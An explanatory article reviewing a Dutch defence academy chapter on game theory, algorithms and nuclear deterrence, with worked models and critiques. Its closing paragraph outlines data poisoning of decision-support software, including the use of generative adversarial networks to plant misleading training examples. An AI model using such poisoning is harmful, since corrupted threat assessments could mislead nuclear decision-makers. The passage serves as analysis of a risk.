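# Netherlands Defence Academy work on algorithmic deterrence and AI in nuclear strategy

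## What did the Netherlands Defence Academy publish on AI and nuclear deterrence?

In December 2020 the Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA) published *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age*, a chapter by Roy Lindelauf, a mathematician and former attack helicopter pilot. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to answer an attack with destruction that would outweigh any possible gain. Strategists have long used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when such threats succeed. Lindelauf examines what happens to this approach when computers help make the decisions, and argues that game theory becomes more important to nuclear strategy as algorithms enter it.

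### The academy and its 2020 volume

The NLDA trains officers for the Dutch armed forces. Its Faculty of Military Sciences also does research and publishes some of it in the peer-reviewed *Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies* (NL ARMS). Leiden University Press now publishes the series, which covers subjects from military law to cyber security.

The 2020 edition, *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Osinga and Sweijs, 2021), collects 26 chapters by authors from three continents. Frans Osinga, an air commodore and former F-16 pilot, chaired the academy's War Studies Department. Tim Sweijs was director of research at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. The two editors brought the authors together for a workshop at the Castle of Breda on 9–11 February 2020. The academy dates Lindelauf's chapter to 4 December 2020, but the book has the imprint year 2021.

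The editors wanted to know whether a "fifth wave" of deterrence theory was emerging. They took the count from a 2010 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf. The first wave followed the invention of the atomic bomb. In the second, in the late 1950s and the 1960s, Thomas Schelling and others used game theory to deduce how nuclear rivals should behave. In the third, which took off in the 1970s, researchers tested those deductions against historical cases and statistics, and drew on psychology to question whether leaders reason that way. The fourth came after the Cold War and dealt with so-called rogue states and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorist groups. The editors concluded that a fifth wave had begun but was at an early stage. They also found little empirical research in it, with few studies tracing whether one side sent a deterrent signal and the other understood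 it.

Lindelauf's chapter reads as a defence of the second wave in a part of the book that mostly belongs to the third. It opens the part on rationality, psychology and emotions, and the next chapter, by his NLDA colleague Tom Bijlsma, describes the mental shortcuts that lead decision makers away from the textbook model of rational choice. Besides Lindelauf's, only one chapter in the volume is mainly about AI, and it is by Alex Wilner and Casey Babb of Carleton University in Ottawa. Osinga and Sweijs remarked that the discussion of AI and deterrence went on largely "in an empirical vacuum" because the technology was immature. Lindelauf's sixteen-page chapter reflects this, as it introduces the subject and reports no experiment.

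### Lindelauf and the academy's later work

Lindelauf flew Apache helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force before earning master's degrees in aerospace engineering and applied mathematics at Delft. In his 2011 doctoral thesis at Tilburg University, which HCSS lists as "Design and Analysis of Covert Networks, Affiliations and Projects", he applied game theory and the mathematics of networks to groups that operate in secret. He was an assistant professor of quantitative intelligence analysis at the NLDA when the deterrence chapter appeared.

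He has since become a professor there. In *De Strateeg* in November 2026, de Cuijper (2026) gave his field as data science and AI. According to *Defence Tech Day 2026*, the programme of a conference held that May, he also has an endowed chair at Tilburg and leads the defence ministry's Data Science Centre of Excellence, which he helped to found. The centre works on drone swarms, disinformation and decision-support software, which analyses data or ranks options for a human decision-maker.

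The academy's later publications show the same shift towards applied data science, and none devoted to AI and nuclear deterrence has come to light. The obvious place for one was the 2022 edition of NL ARMS, *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres, 2023), which collects work on data in the armed forces. Lindelauf co-wrote three of its chapters, on planning helicopter missions, on information overload in intelligence organisations, and on the trade-off between privacy and the performance of algorithms. *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (Meerveld and Lindelauf) surveys research on a question close to that of the 2020 chapter, but for military decisions in general. Tilburg University also lists an October 2025 article by Lindelauf and three co-authors on putting the principles of responsible military AI into practice.

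The yearbook has since moved to other themes. *The Art of Scaling* (Zijderveld, Baudet and colleagues, 2025) covers how armed forces adapt quickly to crisis and war, and *Who Owns War?* (2025) covers the role of non-state actors in war. The 2026 edition, *Advances in Anti-Access and Area Denial (A2/AD)* by Dado, Janssen and colleagues, comes closest to deterrence. It examines a defensive posture that makes intervention riskier for a stronger enemy, but it is about keeping forces out of an area, not nuclear threats. The 2020 chapter is still the best source for the academy's view of AI in nuclear strategy.

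### Deterrence, credibility and stability

Lindelauf describes deterrence as one player threatening another to prevent an aggressive act that the other has not yet committed but seems willing to commit. Its success depends on credibility, meaning how strongly the threatened side believes the threat would be carried out. Lindelauf ties credibility to what the attacker believes about the defender's capabilities. This is too narrow for nuclear weapons, because an enemy that knows the United States could destroy its cities may well doubt that it would do so for an ally across an ocean, when American cities would be next. Paul van Hooft's chapter in the volume discusses this American guarantee to allies, whose weak point is will at least as much as capability.

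It is also hard to tell when deterrence has succeeded. Lawrence Freedman, the historian of strategy who wrote the volume's introduction, points out that when nothing happens, the threat may have worked, or the other side may never have intended anything hostile. Nuclear wars that did not occur are therefore poor data, which is one reason the field has relied so heavily on models.

In nuclear strategy, a first strike opens the nuclear exchange, often with the aim of destroying the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can launch them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. If a state is confident that enough of its weapons would survive, for instance on submarines at sea, it can wait when an alarm comes in, and its enemy gains nothing by going first. A state that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to launch early, and an enemy that sees this has a reason to launch even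 earlier.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. It can break down without anyone wanting a war. Bijlsma recounts the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that a state may strike first simply because it is sure the other side is about to attack.

### What a game is

Game theory developed alongside operations research, the science of planning by calculation that came out of the Second World War. Game theory deals with several decision makers who each have to allow for the others, whereas operations research typically deals with only one.

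A game consists of players, their available strategies, their payoffs, and what each player knows. A strategy is a plan for playing the game. A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for one player. When chance is involved, the distances between the numbers matter as well as their order.

Theorists draw games that unfold move by move as trees and solve them by backward induction. They start from the last move, work out what the player there would choose, and reason back to the first. This gives a quick test of a threat, which is whether the defender would still gain by retaliating once the attack has happened. If not, an attacker who reasons the same way will not believe the threat.

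In other games the players choose without seeing each other's choice. To illustrate these, Lindelauf leaves nuclear weapons aside and turns to a remote island where smugglers drop off drugs at one of two sites, A or B. A drop at A holds two kilos and a drop at B holds one. The police can watch only one site at a time. They want to seize as much as possible, and the smugglers want to lose as little as possible. The payoffs to the police, in kilos seized, are these:

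| | Smugglers use A | Smugglers use B |
|---|---|---|
| **Police watch A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Police watch B** | 0 | 1 |

Any fixed plan fails once the other side adapts to it. If the police always watch A, the smugglers use B. The police then do better to move to B, which sends the smugglers back to A, and the cycle repeats. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this game's equilibrium, both sides use a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among options at random with fixed probabilities.

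Let *p* be the probability that the police watch A. A smuggler who uses A loses 2*p* kilos on average, and one who uses B loses 1 − *p*. If those amounts differed, the smugglers would always pick the site with the smaller average loss, and the police could exploit the habit. So in equilibrium 2*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3.

The same reasoning determines the smugglers' plan. If they use A with probability *q*, the police seize 2*q* kilos on average by watching A and 1 − *q* by watching B. These amounts are equal when *q* is also 1/3. The police then seize an average of 2/3 of a kilo per observation wherever they watch, or about 67 kilos in a hundred observations. Lindelauf suggests that the police throw a die each time, going to B on a one, two, three or four and to A otherwise, so that the smugglers can't predict the next choice even if they know the odds.

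The police should spend most of their time at the poorer site, B, because smugglers caught at A lose twice as much, so half as much watching is enough to keep them wary of A. If the police split their time evenly, the smugglers would lose an average of one kilo per trip to A but only half a kilo per trip to B. They would always use B, and the police would seize half a kilo per observation instead of two thirds of a kilo.

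The answer also depends on what the payoffs measure, which Lindelauf does not mention. Suppose the smugglers care about the kilos they land and the police want to keep that number down. A smuggler then lands an average of 2(1 − *p*) kilos at A and *p* at B. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, so the police should now watch the richer site two times out of three. This reverses the earlier advice, although only the assumption about what the players want has changed.

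Unlike nuclear deterrence, the smuggling game is zero-sum, so one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. A nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, and deterrence depends on threatening an outcome that the threatener also dreads. A zero-sum game cannot represent such a threat, so models of nuclear crisis need payoffs that let both players lose.

### The argument in outline

Lindelauf does not number the steps of his argument. Put in order, they run as follows.

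1. **Human judgement is biased.** People make poor decisions under uncertainty, and they do so consistently and systematically. Lindelauf relies here on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and on the finding that the mental models people carry of the world are incomplete and unstable. With nuclear weapons, the price of such errors could be total destruction.

2. **Game theory prescribes consistent choices.** A formal model starts from explicit assumptions and draws only the conclusions that follow from them. Lindelauf's comparison is with elections. The economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few properties that people expect of any fair voting method, and proved that with three or more candidates only a dictatorship has them all. Informal reasoning had missed this, and Lindelauf expects that informal reasoning about deterrence hides similar mistakes. He presents game theory as prescriptive, a guide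 to what a decision maker ought to do, and not as a description of what decision makers in fact do. Critics of rational deterrence theory, the body of theory that assumes players who choose what serves their preferences best, have in his view overlooked that difference.

3. **Autonomous systems will probably take part in nuclear strategy.** Lindelauf calls it "highly likely" that autonomous or semi-autonomous systems will play some part, and expects algorithmic analysis to feed into the decisions that people make.

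4. **The algorithms in those systems draw on game theory.** Engineers use it, for example, to train several programs that must cooperate or compete with one another.

5. **Therefore rational deterrence theory should be an integral element of strategic thinking about nuclear deterrence.** Otherwise, Lindelauf writes, "it might as well be game over".

Steps 3 and 4 are partly forecasts, and Lindelauf backs them with examples and citations instead of measurements. Even if both are right, they support less than he concludes. Strategists who rely on software that uses game theory need to understand the theory to know what the software is likely to recommend. That is a good reason to teach the subject at a defence academy, but it does not show that presidents and generals behave as the theory assumes, or that a government should base its nuclear policy on it.

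## Do the failures of simple game models discredit rational deterrence theory?

Lindelauf admits that the games strategists commonly use "fail to explain the empirics of deterrence", meaning what states have actually done. He thinks critics wrongly blame the assumption that players are rational. In his view, the early models were too simple, and game theory in any case prescribes how players should act.

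The point about simplicity is convincing, but the point about advice is weaker, because a government can't work out how to deter an enemy without predicting how that enemy will react.

### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two teenagers drive at each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses. Lindelauf presents it as a model of a nuclear crisis, in which swerving stands for not attacking and driving on for attacking. Each side ranks the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

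1. It attacks and the other side does not.
2. Neither side attacks.
3. The other side attacks and it does not.
4. Both attack and destroy each other.

Lindelauf gives only this order. Working out the role of chance takes numbers, and 1, 0, −1 and −10 will do as an illustration. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A attacks** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

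Peace is not a Nash equilibrium here, because a side that expects the other to hold back gains by attacking. Mutual destruction isn't one either, since each side would do better to hold back. The only two equilibria in pure strategies, which are plans without any element of chance, are those in which one side attacks and the other holds back. Lindelauf rightly says that this result does not represent reality.

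A third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, adds a good deal to the discussion, although he mentions it only in a footnote and says it does not. Let *p* be the probability that B attacks. A then gets (1 − *p*) − 10*p* on average by attacking, and −*p* by holding back. These payoffs are equal when *p* = 0.1. The same calculation applies to B, so each side attacks with probability 0.1. Both attack in 1% of cases, one side alone attacks in 18%, and neither attacks in the remaining 81%.

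If each side loses 100 instead of 10 in mutual destruction, each attacks with probability 0.01, and the chance that both attack falls from 1% to 0.01%. This resembles an old argument for nuclear weapons. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the political scientist Frank Zagare quotes Kenneth Waltz's view that the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero" as the potential losses rise. But the model's odds are for a single crisis. Over a hundred independent crises, a 1% risk in each gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, and a 0.01% risk gives about a 1% chance.

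The mixed equilibrium is odd as advice. Each side's probability of attacking depends on the other side's payoffs, as in the smuggling game. Suppose A would lose 100 from mutual destruction and B only 10. In equilibrium A attacks with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.01, so the country with far more to lose is ten times as likely to attack. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, cites an objection of this kind by the game theorist Barry O'Neill and concludes that the equilibrium fails as a guide to action. This is awkward for Lindelauf, who defends game theory as a guide to action.

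Chicken is also a poor model of nuclear war. Its players choose without seeing each other's move, whereas a country that has suffered a nuclear strike may still be able to retaliate. The game's ranking of outcomes implies that the country would prefer not to retaliate. Quackenbush (2010), in *Deterrence theory*, finds it hard to imagine a state with that preference, and points out that the classical theory assumes every state has it. Lindelauf makes related criticisms, including that the game leaves no room for step-by-step escalation.

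Chicken makes more sense for the stage of a crisis before anyone launches a weapon, when each side decides whether to stand firm or back down. Schelling and others looked for ways to win at that stage by committing first, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel. If the other driver sees this, the only sensible response is to swerve. But Zagare cites statistical studies by Paul Huth and Vesna Danilovic that give such tactics little support.

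### The defender's dilemma

A simpler game lets the defender respond. Lindelauf takes the rudimentary asymmetric deterrence game from a 2016 survey by Stephen Quackenbush and Zagare. A challenger either leaves the status quo alone or attacks. If it attacks, the defender either concedes or fights. The table ranks the outcomes from 3 (best) to 1 (worst), with the challenger's ranking first:

| Outcome | Conflict is worst for both | Defender prefers conflict to conceding |
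|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Defender concedes | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Conflict | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Solution** | **Challenger attacks, defender concedes** | **Challenger leaves the status quo alone** |

Backward induction gives both solutions. When conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, a defender under attack would rather concede. The challenger knows this and attacks, so deterrence fails. This is paradoxical because many strategists thought the horror of nuclear war made deterrence stable.

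Lindelauf replies that changing the payoffs easily resolves the paradox, so the fault is in the modelling and not in decision theory. The payoffs in the right-hand column do resolve it. The defender there prefers conflict to conceding and will fight, so the challenger, who prefers the status quo to a fight, does not challenge. Quackenbush and Zagare resolve the paradox in the same way, so Lindelauf's reply does not rebut their work.

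An analyst who uses the new payoffs still has to explain why a government would choose nuclear war over a concession. If its own cities are already in ruins, it may have little left to lose. The preference is much harder to believe if only an ally has been attacked. Danilovic's results suggest that a state's interests in a region are a good guide to whether it will fight there. Anger could also make retaliation attractive in itself, and automatic retaliation would remove the choice. But the analyst can't infer the preference from the fact that deterrence worked and then use it to explain why deterrence worked.

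Schelling had a different solution, in which the defender threatens to let a crisis get out of hand. It may be irrational to start a nuclear war on purpose but rational to accept some risk of one. Quackenbush doubts that such threats are believable, because the standard example of an accidental war is the First World War, and historical research suggests that governments chose it deliberately. That weakens the example more than the idea, since a false alarm could still start a nuclear war.

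### Perfect deterrence theory

Zagare and Marc Kilgour based a theory on letting players' preferences vary. They call it perfect deterrence theory because it requires players to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. In it, a threat is credible if the side making it would prefer to carry it out when the time came. The threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than the status quo.

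One of the theory's basic games adds a third move. If the defender resists a demand, the challenger must either press on or back down. Zagare works through three versions:

| Preferences | Challenger, if the defender resists | Defender, if challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger prefers conflict to the status quo, and defender prefers conflict to conceding | Presses on | Resists | Conflict |
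| Conflict is worst for both | Backs down | Resists | Status quo holds |
| Conflict is worst for the defender, but challenger prefers it to backing down | Presses on | Concedes | Defender concedes |

In the first version, the defender's threat is credible, but deterrence fails because the threatened punishment would not hurt the challenger enough. In the second, neither side would go through with a war, yet deterrence works because the challenger expects to have to back down and would rather not start.

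The second version also qualifies the paradox. Quackenbush writes that deterrence can never succeed if conflict is always the worst outcome. That is true of the two-move game but not of this one, where the challenger has a chance to back down. Lindelauf is therefore right that the paradox depends on modelling choices, which include the order of moves as well as the payoffs. Whether the extra move is realistic depends on the case, since a state can recall its ships but not a missile it has launched.

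The theory also differs from Waltz's view of how the destructiveness of war affects deterrence. Up to a certain level, the prospect of a more destructive war makes a threat more effective. Beyond a second level, extra destruction adds nothing to deterrence and can make the threat less believable, because the defender would suffer too. Zagare therefore favours an arsenal just large enough to deter, rather than one that can destroy the enemy many times over.

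The evidence is encouraging but comes mostly from conventional conflicts. Paul Senese and Quackenbush studied 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. As they had predicted from the theory, settlements that one side imposed lasted longer than negotiated ones. Quackenbush also tested the theory's predictions about outcomes and found general support for them. Nuclear weapons did not exist for more than half of the period from 1816 to 1992, and few pairs of states have had them since, so these results provide little evidence about nuclear deterrence.

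### Repeated games and hidden information

Lindelauf's other answer to the critics is that game theorists have long since moved beyond one-off games in which everybody knows everything. They can add players, for instance. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023), written for a project supporting US Strategic Command, considers one defender facing two challengers.

Repeated games model rivals who face each other repeatedly. The usual example is an arms race modelled as a prisoner's dilemma. In Zagare's *Game Theory*, a state gets 4 if it alone arms, 3 if neither arms, 2 if both arm and 1 if only the other arms. Whatever the other does, each state does better by arming, so both arm and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had armed.

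Repetition can change this. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Lindelauf notes that this simple rule did surprisingly well in comparisons of strategies. If we treat the ranks as amounts and assume that each round has a probability *d* of being followed by another, a state that never arms against tit-for-tat gets 3 every round. One that always arms gets 4 once and 2 from then on. Never arming gives at least as high an expected total if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2, meaning the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop.

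Repeated-game models suit arms races and minor crises better than nuclear war, because there may be no next round after a nuclear war. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one side wrongly believes that the other has armed, it arms in reply, the other does the same, and the two can keep retaliating against each other.

John Harsanyi modelled players who are unsure of each other's preferences by having them assign probabilities to the kinds of opponent they might be facing. In the deterrence game, let *c* be the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender would fight. With payoffs of 1 for a concession, 0 for the status quo and −10 for conflict, the expected payoff of attacking is (1 − *c*) − 10*c*, which is positive only if *c* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the payoff for conflict is −100, the threshold drops to about 1%.

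A threat can work even if the challenger thinks the defender will probably give in. This supports part of the older intuition about nuclear weapons, and it supports Lindelauf's argument more than changing the payoffs does. But a more destructive war may also lower *c*, since the defender has more to fear from it. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

Lindelauf also describes work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler on repeated games in which one side has secret information. That side can benefit from its secret only by acting on it, which gives some of the secret away. Lindelauf compares that side to a policy maker who sends a negotiator and must decide how much to tell him. In general, the best course is to reveal part of the information by a random rule.

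As a made-up example, suppose a state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state always tells its negotiator to be tough, and a weak one does so half the time. A negotiator told to be tough can then infer that the state is strong with probability 2/3, up from 1/2. He still doesn't know whether it is strong, so he can't reveal that.

These models include the escalation, uncertainty and learning that critics say game theory leaves out. But they require much more information, including probabilities for which no one has a reliable source in a nuclear crisis.

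### Advice depends on prediction

In the smuggling example, the police could ignore the smugglers' psychology because their mixed strategy brought in the same average amount whatever the smugglers did. But in Chicken, a player's average payoff depends on what the opponent does, so good advice for one player requires a correct description of the other. With the payoffs used earlier, a side that attacks with probability 0.1 gets 0.1 on average against an opponent that always holds back, and −1.9 against one that always attacks.

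This is the main weakness in Lindelauf's defence, and his own starting point, that people make consistent mistakes under uncertainty, makes it worse. Enemy leaders would make such mistakes too, and a defender who assumes otherwise may threaten the wrong thing. Lindelauf cites a 1989 article by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein as an example of the criticism he considers unjust. In the same volume, Samuel Zilincik of the University of Defence in Brno and Isabelle Duyvesteyn of Leiden University describe findings that matter to anyone giving advice. They credit Lebow, Stein and Robert Jervis with finding that challengers often ignored or misread threats, and they cite Lebow's point that a threat can cause anger where the defender meant to cause fear.

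Bijlsma describes several mental shortcuts that could have this effect. One is the tendency to look for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, he writes, American aircraft searched only to the south, where the nearest Japanese naval base was, but the Japanese came from the north.

Bijlsma also discusses prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, feel losses more strongly, and take bigger risks to avoid them. A state should therefore be easier to deter from seizing new territory than from recovering territory it has lost. The calculation above can include part of this. If the challenger counts the status quo as a loss of 1 instead of 0, it attacks whenever *c* is below about 18%, twice the earlier threshold. But game theory can't determine what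 the challenger regards as a loss, so someone has to find that out by other means.

Zilincik and Duyvesteyn go further and put emotion at the centre of deterrence. Fear tends to make people pessimistic and cautious, while anger makes them optimistic and readier to take risks. They apply this to the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, which Washington justified as deterrence. They find both anger and fear in Iran, and read its limited missile response, which killed no one, as a sign of fear. Their evidence is thin, because they identified emotions partly from press commentary and partly from the behaviour the emotions were supposed to explain. A government calmly weighing its chances against the United States might also have limited its response.

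Quackenbush's answer to the psychologists is that rational choice theory requires only that people choose what they prefer given how they see the situation. They may be emotional or badly informed, and they need not have calculated anything. Most of the psychological evidence therefore does not contradict the theory, but Quackenbush himself says that showing an action to be irrational is "immensely difficult if not impossible". Because the assumption fits almost any behaviour, it rules out very little unless someone measures the preferences separately.

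### Does strict game theory recommend striking first?

Game theory might be dangerous even as advice. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014), the economist Alexander Field argues that a nuclear standoff is a prisoner's dilemma if both sides care only about themselves and an attack has some chance of disarming the enemy. Attacking is then the best choice whatever the other side does. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, did urge an early attack on the Soviet Union. Field concludes that the theory failed to predict the Cold War peace and offers no useful guidance.

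Zagare replies that Field's game leaves out retaliation. If the ranking of outcomes stays the same but a side that held back can respond to an attack, it will retaliate, because it prefers fighting (worth 2) to losing (worth 1). The attacker then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. Peace therefore becomes an equilibrium in which each side holds fire but is ready to strike back. War remains an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack gains nothing by waiting.

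That refutes the claim that rational players must attack, but the players still can't tell from it which equilibrium they are in. Zagare's game may also overstate how safe peace is, because a war is worth 2 to each side no matter who starts it. If striking first destroyed some of the enemy's weapons, a side that expected war would do better by going first. Zagare also considers players who are unsure whether the other will retaliate, and finds that peace can still be an equilibrium. Much then depends on whether each side believes the other's weapons would survive a first strike.

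S. M. Amadae (2016), in *Deterrence*, objects that strict game theory leads to plans for using nuclear weapons in war, because a threat is credible only if a state is prepared to carry it out and intends to. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, each side holds its weapons in reserve to answer an attack. Zagare also insists on credible threats, but favors small arsenals and cooperation with rivals who cooperate in return. The policy that follows from the theory therefore depends heavily on the payoffs and the available moves.

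### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

Lindelauf hopes game theory can give deterrence a foundation of explicit axioms, as Arrow's theorem did for elections. But he overstates the theorem when he writes that all democratic election methods satisfy Arrow's conditions and that these conditions always lead to a dictator. If that were so, every democratic election with three candidates would have a dictator, meaning one voter whose preferences always decide the result.

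Arrow proved only that no voting method can meet all his conditions. The method must turn any set of voters' rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator. Its ranking of two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. Common voting rules avoid dictatorship by breaking one of the other conditions.

Suppose 100 voters hold an election in which the candidate with the most first choices wins. Of these voters, 45 rank the candidates A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, A, C, and the last 15 rank them C, B, A. A wins with 45 first choices. If the last 15 move C to the bottom, B wins with 55, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B. The rule breaks the last condition, and there is no dictator.

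A more accurate version of the comparison would strengthen Lindelauf's argument. In the deterrence game with two moves, three things cannot all be true: conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, both choose rationally at every move and know that the other will, and the threat of conflict keeps the peace. Informal arguments for nuclear deterrence have often assumed all three. The contradiction can be shown mathematically, but deciding which assumption to drop takes evidence about real governments.

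## Where does Lindelauf expect algorithms to enter nuclear decisions?

In his chapter for Osinga and Sweijs, Lindelauf expects algorithms to enter nuclear strategy through software that helps people choose targets, autonomous weapons that work with or against each other, and attacks on the systems that run nuclear forces. He sees a use for game theory in all three. But some of the methods he cites do not account for the enemy, and the AI projects that the American military has made public mostly sort and combine sensor data.

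### Decision support and the Shapley value

Lindelauf divides military targeting into six phases and expects software to do part of the second, in which staff analyse, check and rank possible targets. He expects this because surveillance now produces more data than analysts can go through in time. One of his examples is tracking an enemy's missile launchers for counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the enemy's nuclear forces.

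For the ranking he proposes the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, which deals with players who can form alliances, and it measures how much each player adds to what a group achieves. Imagine that the players join one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the group's value rises when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining. For player *i* among *n* players, it is

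φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*. The group's value is *v*(*S*), its size is |*S*|, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

As an example, take three warning sensors. Together they cover an area only if sensor 1 and at least one of the others are working. Full coverage is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0, so in each order the whole value goes to the sensor that completes the coverage:

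| Order of joining | Sensor that completes coverage |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Sensor 1 completes the coverage in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Sensors 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. Sensor 1's value is higher because no other sensor can replace it, while sensors 2 and 3 can replace each other.

Lindelauf connects the Shapley value to the problem of choosing a set of targets when cost and capacity are limited. Ranking by Shapley value doesn't solve that problem. Suppose sensors A and B both cover the same region, worth 10, and sensor C covers a different region, worth 4. Their Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. A commander who can choose only two sensors and follows the ranking would pick A and B, which are worth 10 together. A and C would be worth 14.

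People also have to supply *v*. Thirty players can form more than a billion groups, and somebody must decide what each group is worth, or at least write a rule for calculating it. In 2018 Lindelauf and three colleagues published a way of approximating the Shapley value and applied it to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Approximation makes the calculation easier, but a person still has to judge what matters.

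The bigger gap is that this use of the theory leaves out the enemy's decisions, because the "players" are targets, which choose nothing. Software could therefore compute Shapley values perfectly without containing any theory of deterrence. An enemy who suspects that someone is ranking its launchers can move them, build decoys or decide to fire early. Predicting those responses takes a non-cooperative game like the one between the police and the smugglers.

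### Autonomous systems that learn together

Engineers use reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn at the same time. This is harder because each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and their behavior keeps changing. Researchers often treat the agents as players in a repeated game, with the rewards as payoffs.

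Lindelauf thinks this method could help autonomous systems coordinate. His nuclear example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian undersea drone that can carry a thermonuclear warhead. It has no crew that needs rest, so it could stay at sea for very long periods. He infers that it will need "smart decision procedures" and will have to deal with other agents.

Six years later, Russia is still working on the Poseidon drone. Vladimir Putin said in July that the country was moving towards finishing it and putting it on combat duty, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). Putin had claimed a successful test in October 2025, in which a submarine launched the drone and its reactor ran for a time, according to Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026). The *Khabarovsk*, the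 first of three submarines meant to carry Poseidon, first put to sea on 17 August 2026. The Russian navy had originally expected the submarine in 2020.

Russian experts expect the first Poseidon drones to go on duty before 2030, according to ifeng's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. One of them, Dmitry Boltenkov, says the drone could wait at a fixed spot in the ocean and start its mission when it receives a signal. This requires good navigation and reliable communications, but not bargaining with other machines. No evidence has emerged that Poseidon learns from experience or uses game theory.

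Lindelauf also writes that the Nash equilibrium is often the "collaboration point" between learning agents. That can happen, but it depends on the game and on how the agents learn. The smuggling game shows what can go wrong. Let *p* again be the probability that the police watch site A, and *q* the probability that the smugglers use it. Suppose that after each round, each side shifts a little towards the site that currently gives it the better average result. With a step size of 0.1, the rules are:

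- new *p* = *p* + 0.1 × (3*q* − 1)
- new *q* = *q* + 0.1 × (1 − 3*p*)

At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/3, nothing changes. But if the police start at 1/2, the two sides chase each other from site to site. The probabilities circle the equilibrium, moving about 4% further from it each round, until one reaches 0 or 1.

Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't make the two sides settle. With very small steps, each side's average over a full circle is close to 1/3, so the long-run totals can look right. At any given moment, though, an observer could tell which site each side favours, which a mixed strategy is meant to prevent. Better learning rules settle in games like this one, but an engineer has to choose one and test it.

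Agents with a shared goal can have the opposite problem and settle too soon. Suppose two survey vessels each choose a radio channel. Each gets 10 if both use the good channel, 2 if both use the poor one, and nothing if they choose differently. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to use the poor channel, because a vessel that switches alone gets nothing. If each starts by using the good channel less than one time in six, the poor one gives the better average result, and both will learn to stay on it.

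### Attacks on command systems

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. Parts of it also serve conventional forces. For example, a satellite that detects missile launches can warn of a nuclear attack and help troops defend against conventional missiles. An enemy might disable the satellite to win a conventional battle, and the victim might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Lindelauf cites a 2018 article by James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, on this danger. It is a form of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict intensifies through steps that neither side meant to have that effect. Lindelauf adds that AI could make cyber attacks on these shared systems more effective.

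He does not model the danger, although Harsanyi's treatment of hidden information suits it well. For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that its enemy is planning a nuclear strike. Suppose also that an enemy planning one would have a 90% chance of attacking the satellite, while an enemy fighting only a conventional war would have a 30% chance. After an attack on the satellite, the government should raise its estimate from 1% to about 3%. If the chance of an attack in a conventional war were only 3%, the estimate should rise to about 23%. The right response therefore depends heavily on how common the government believes such attacks are in conventional war. A program can do the arithmetic, but there is little data for estimating those probabilities.

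Software that learns from examples is also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data so that the program makes mistakes later. Lindelauf warns that this could corrupt decision support in nuclear infrastructure. A program might then flag a harmless event as a threat or overlook a real one. He points out that attackers can poison data using generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks in which one produces fake examples and the other tries to tell them from real ones. He describes no case of poisoned data in a nuclear system and doesn't discuss how an attacker would get access to the data.

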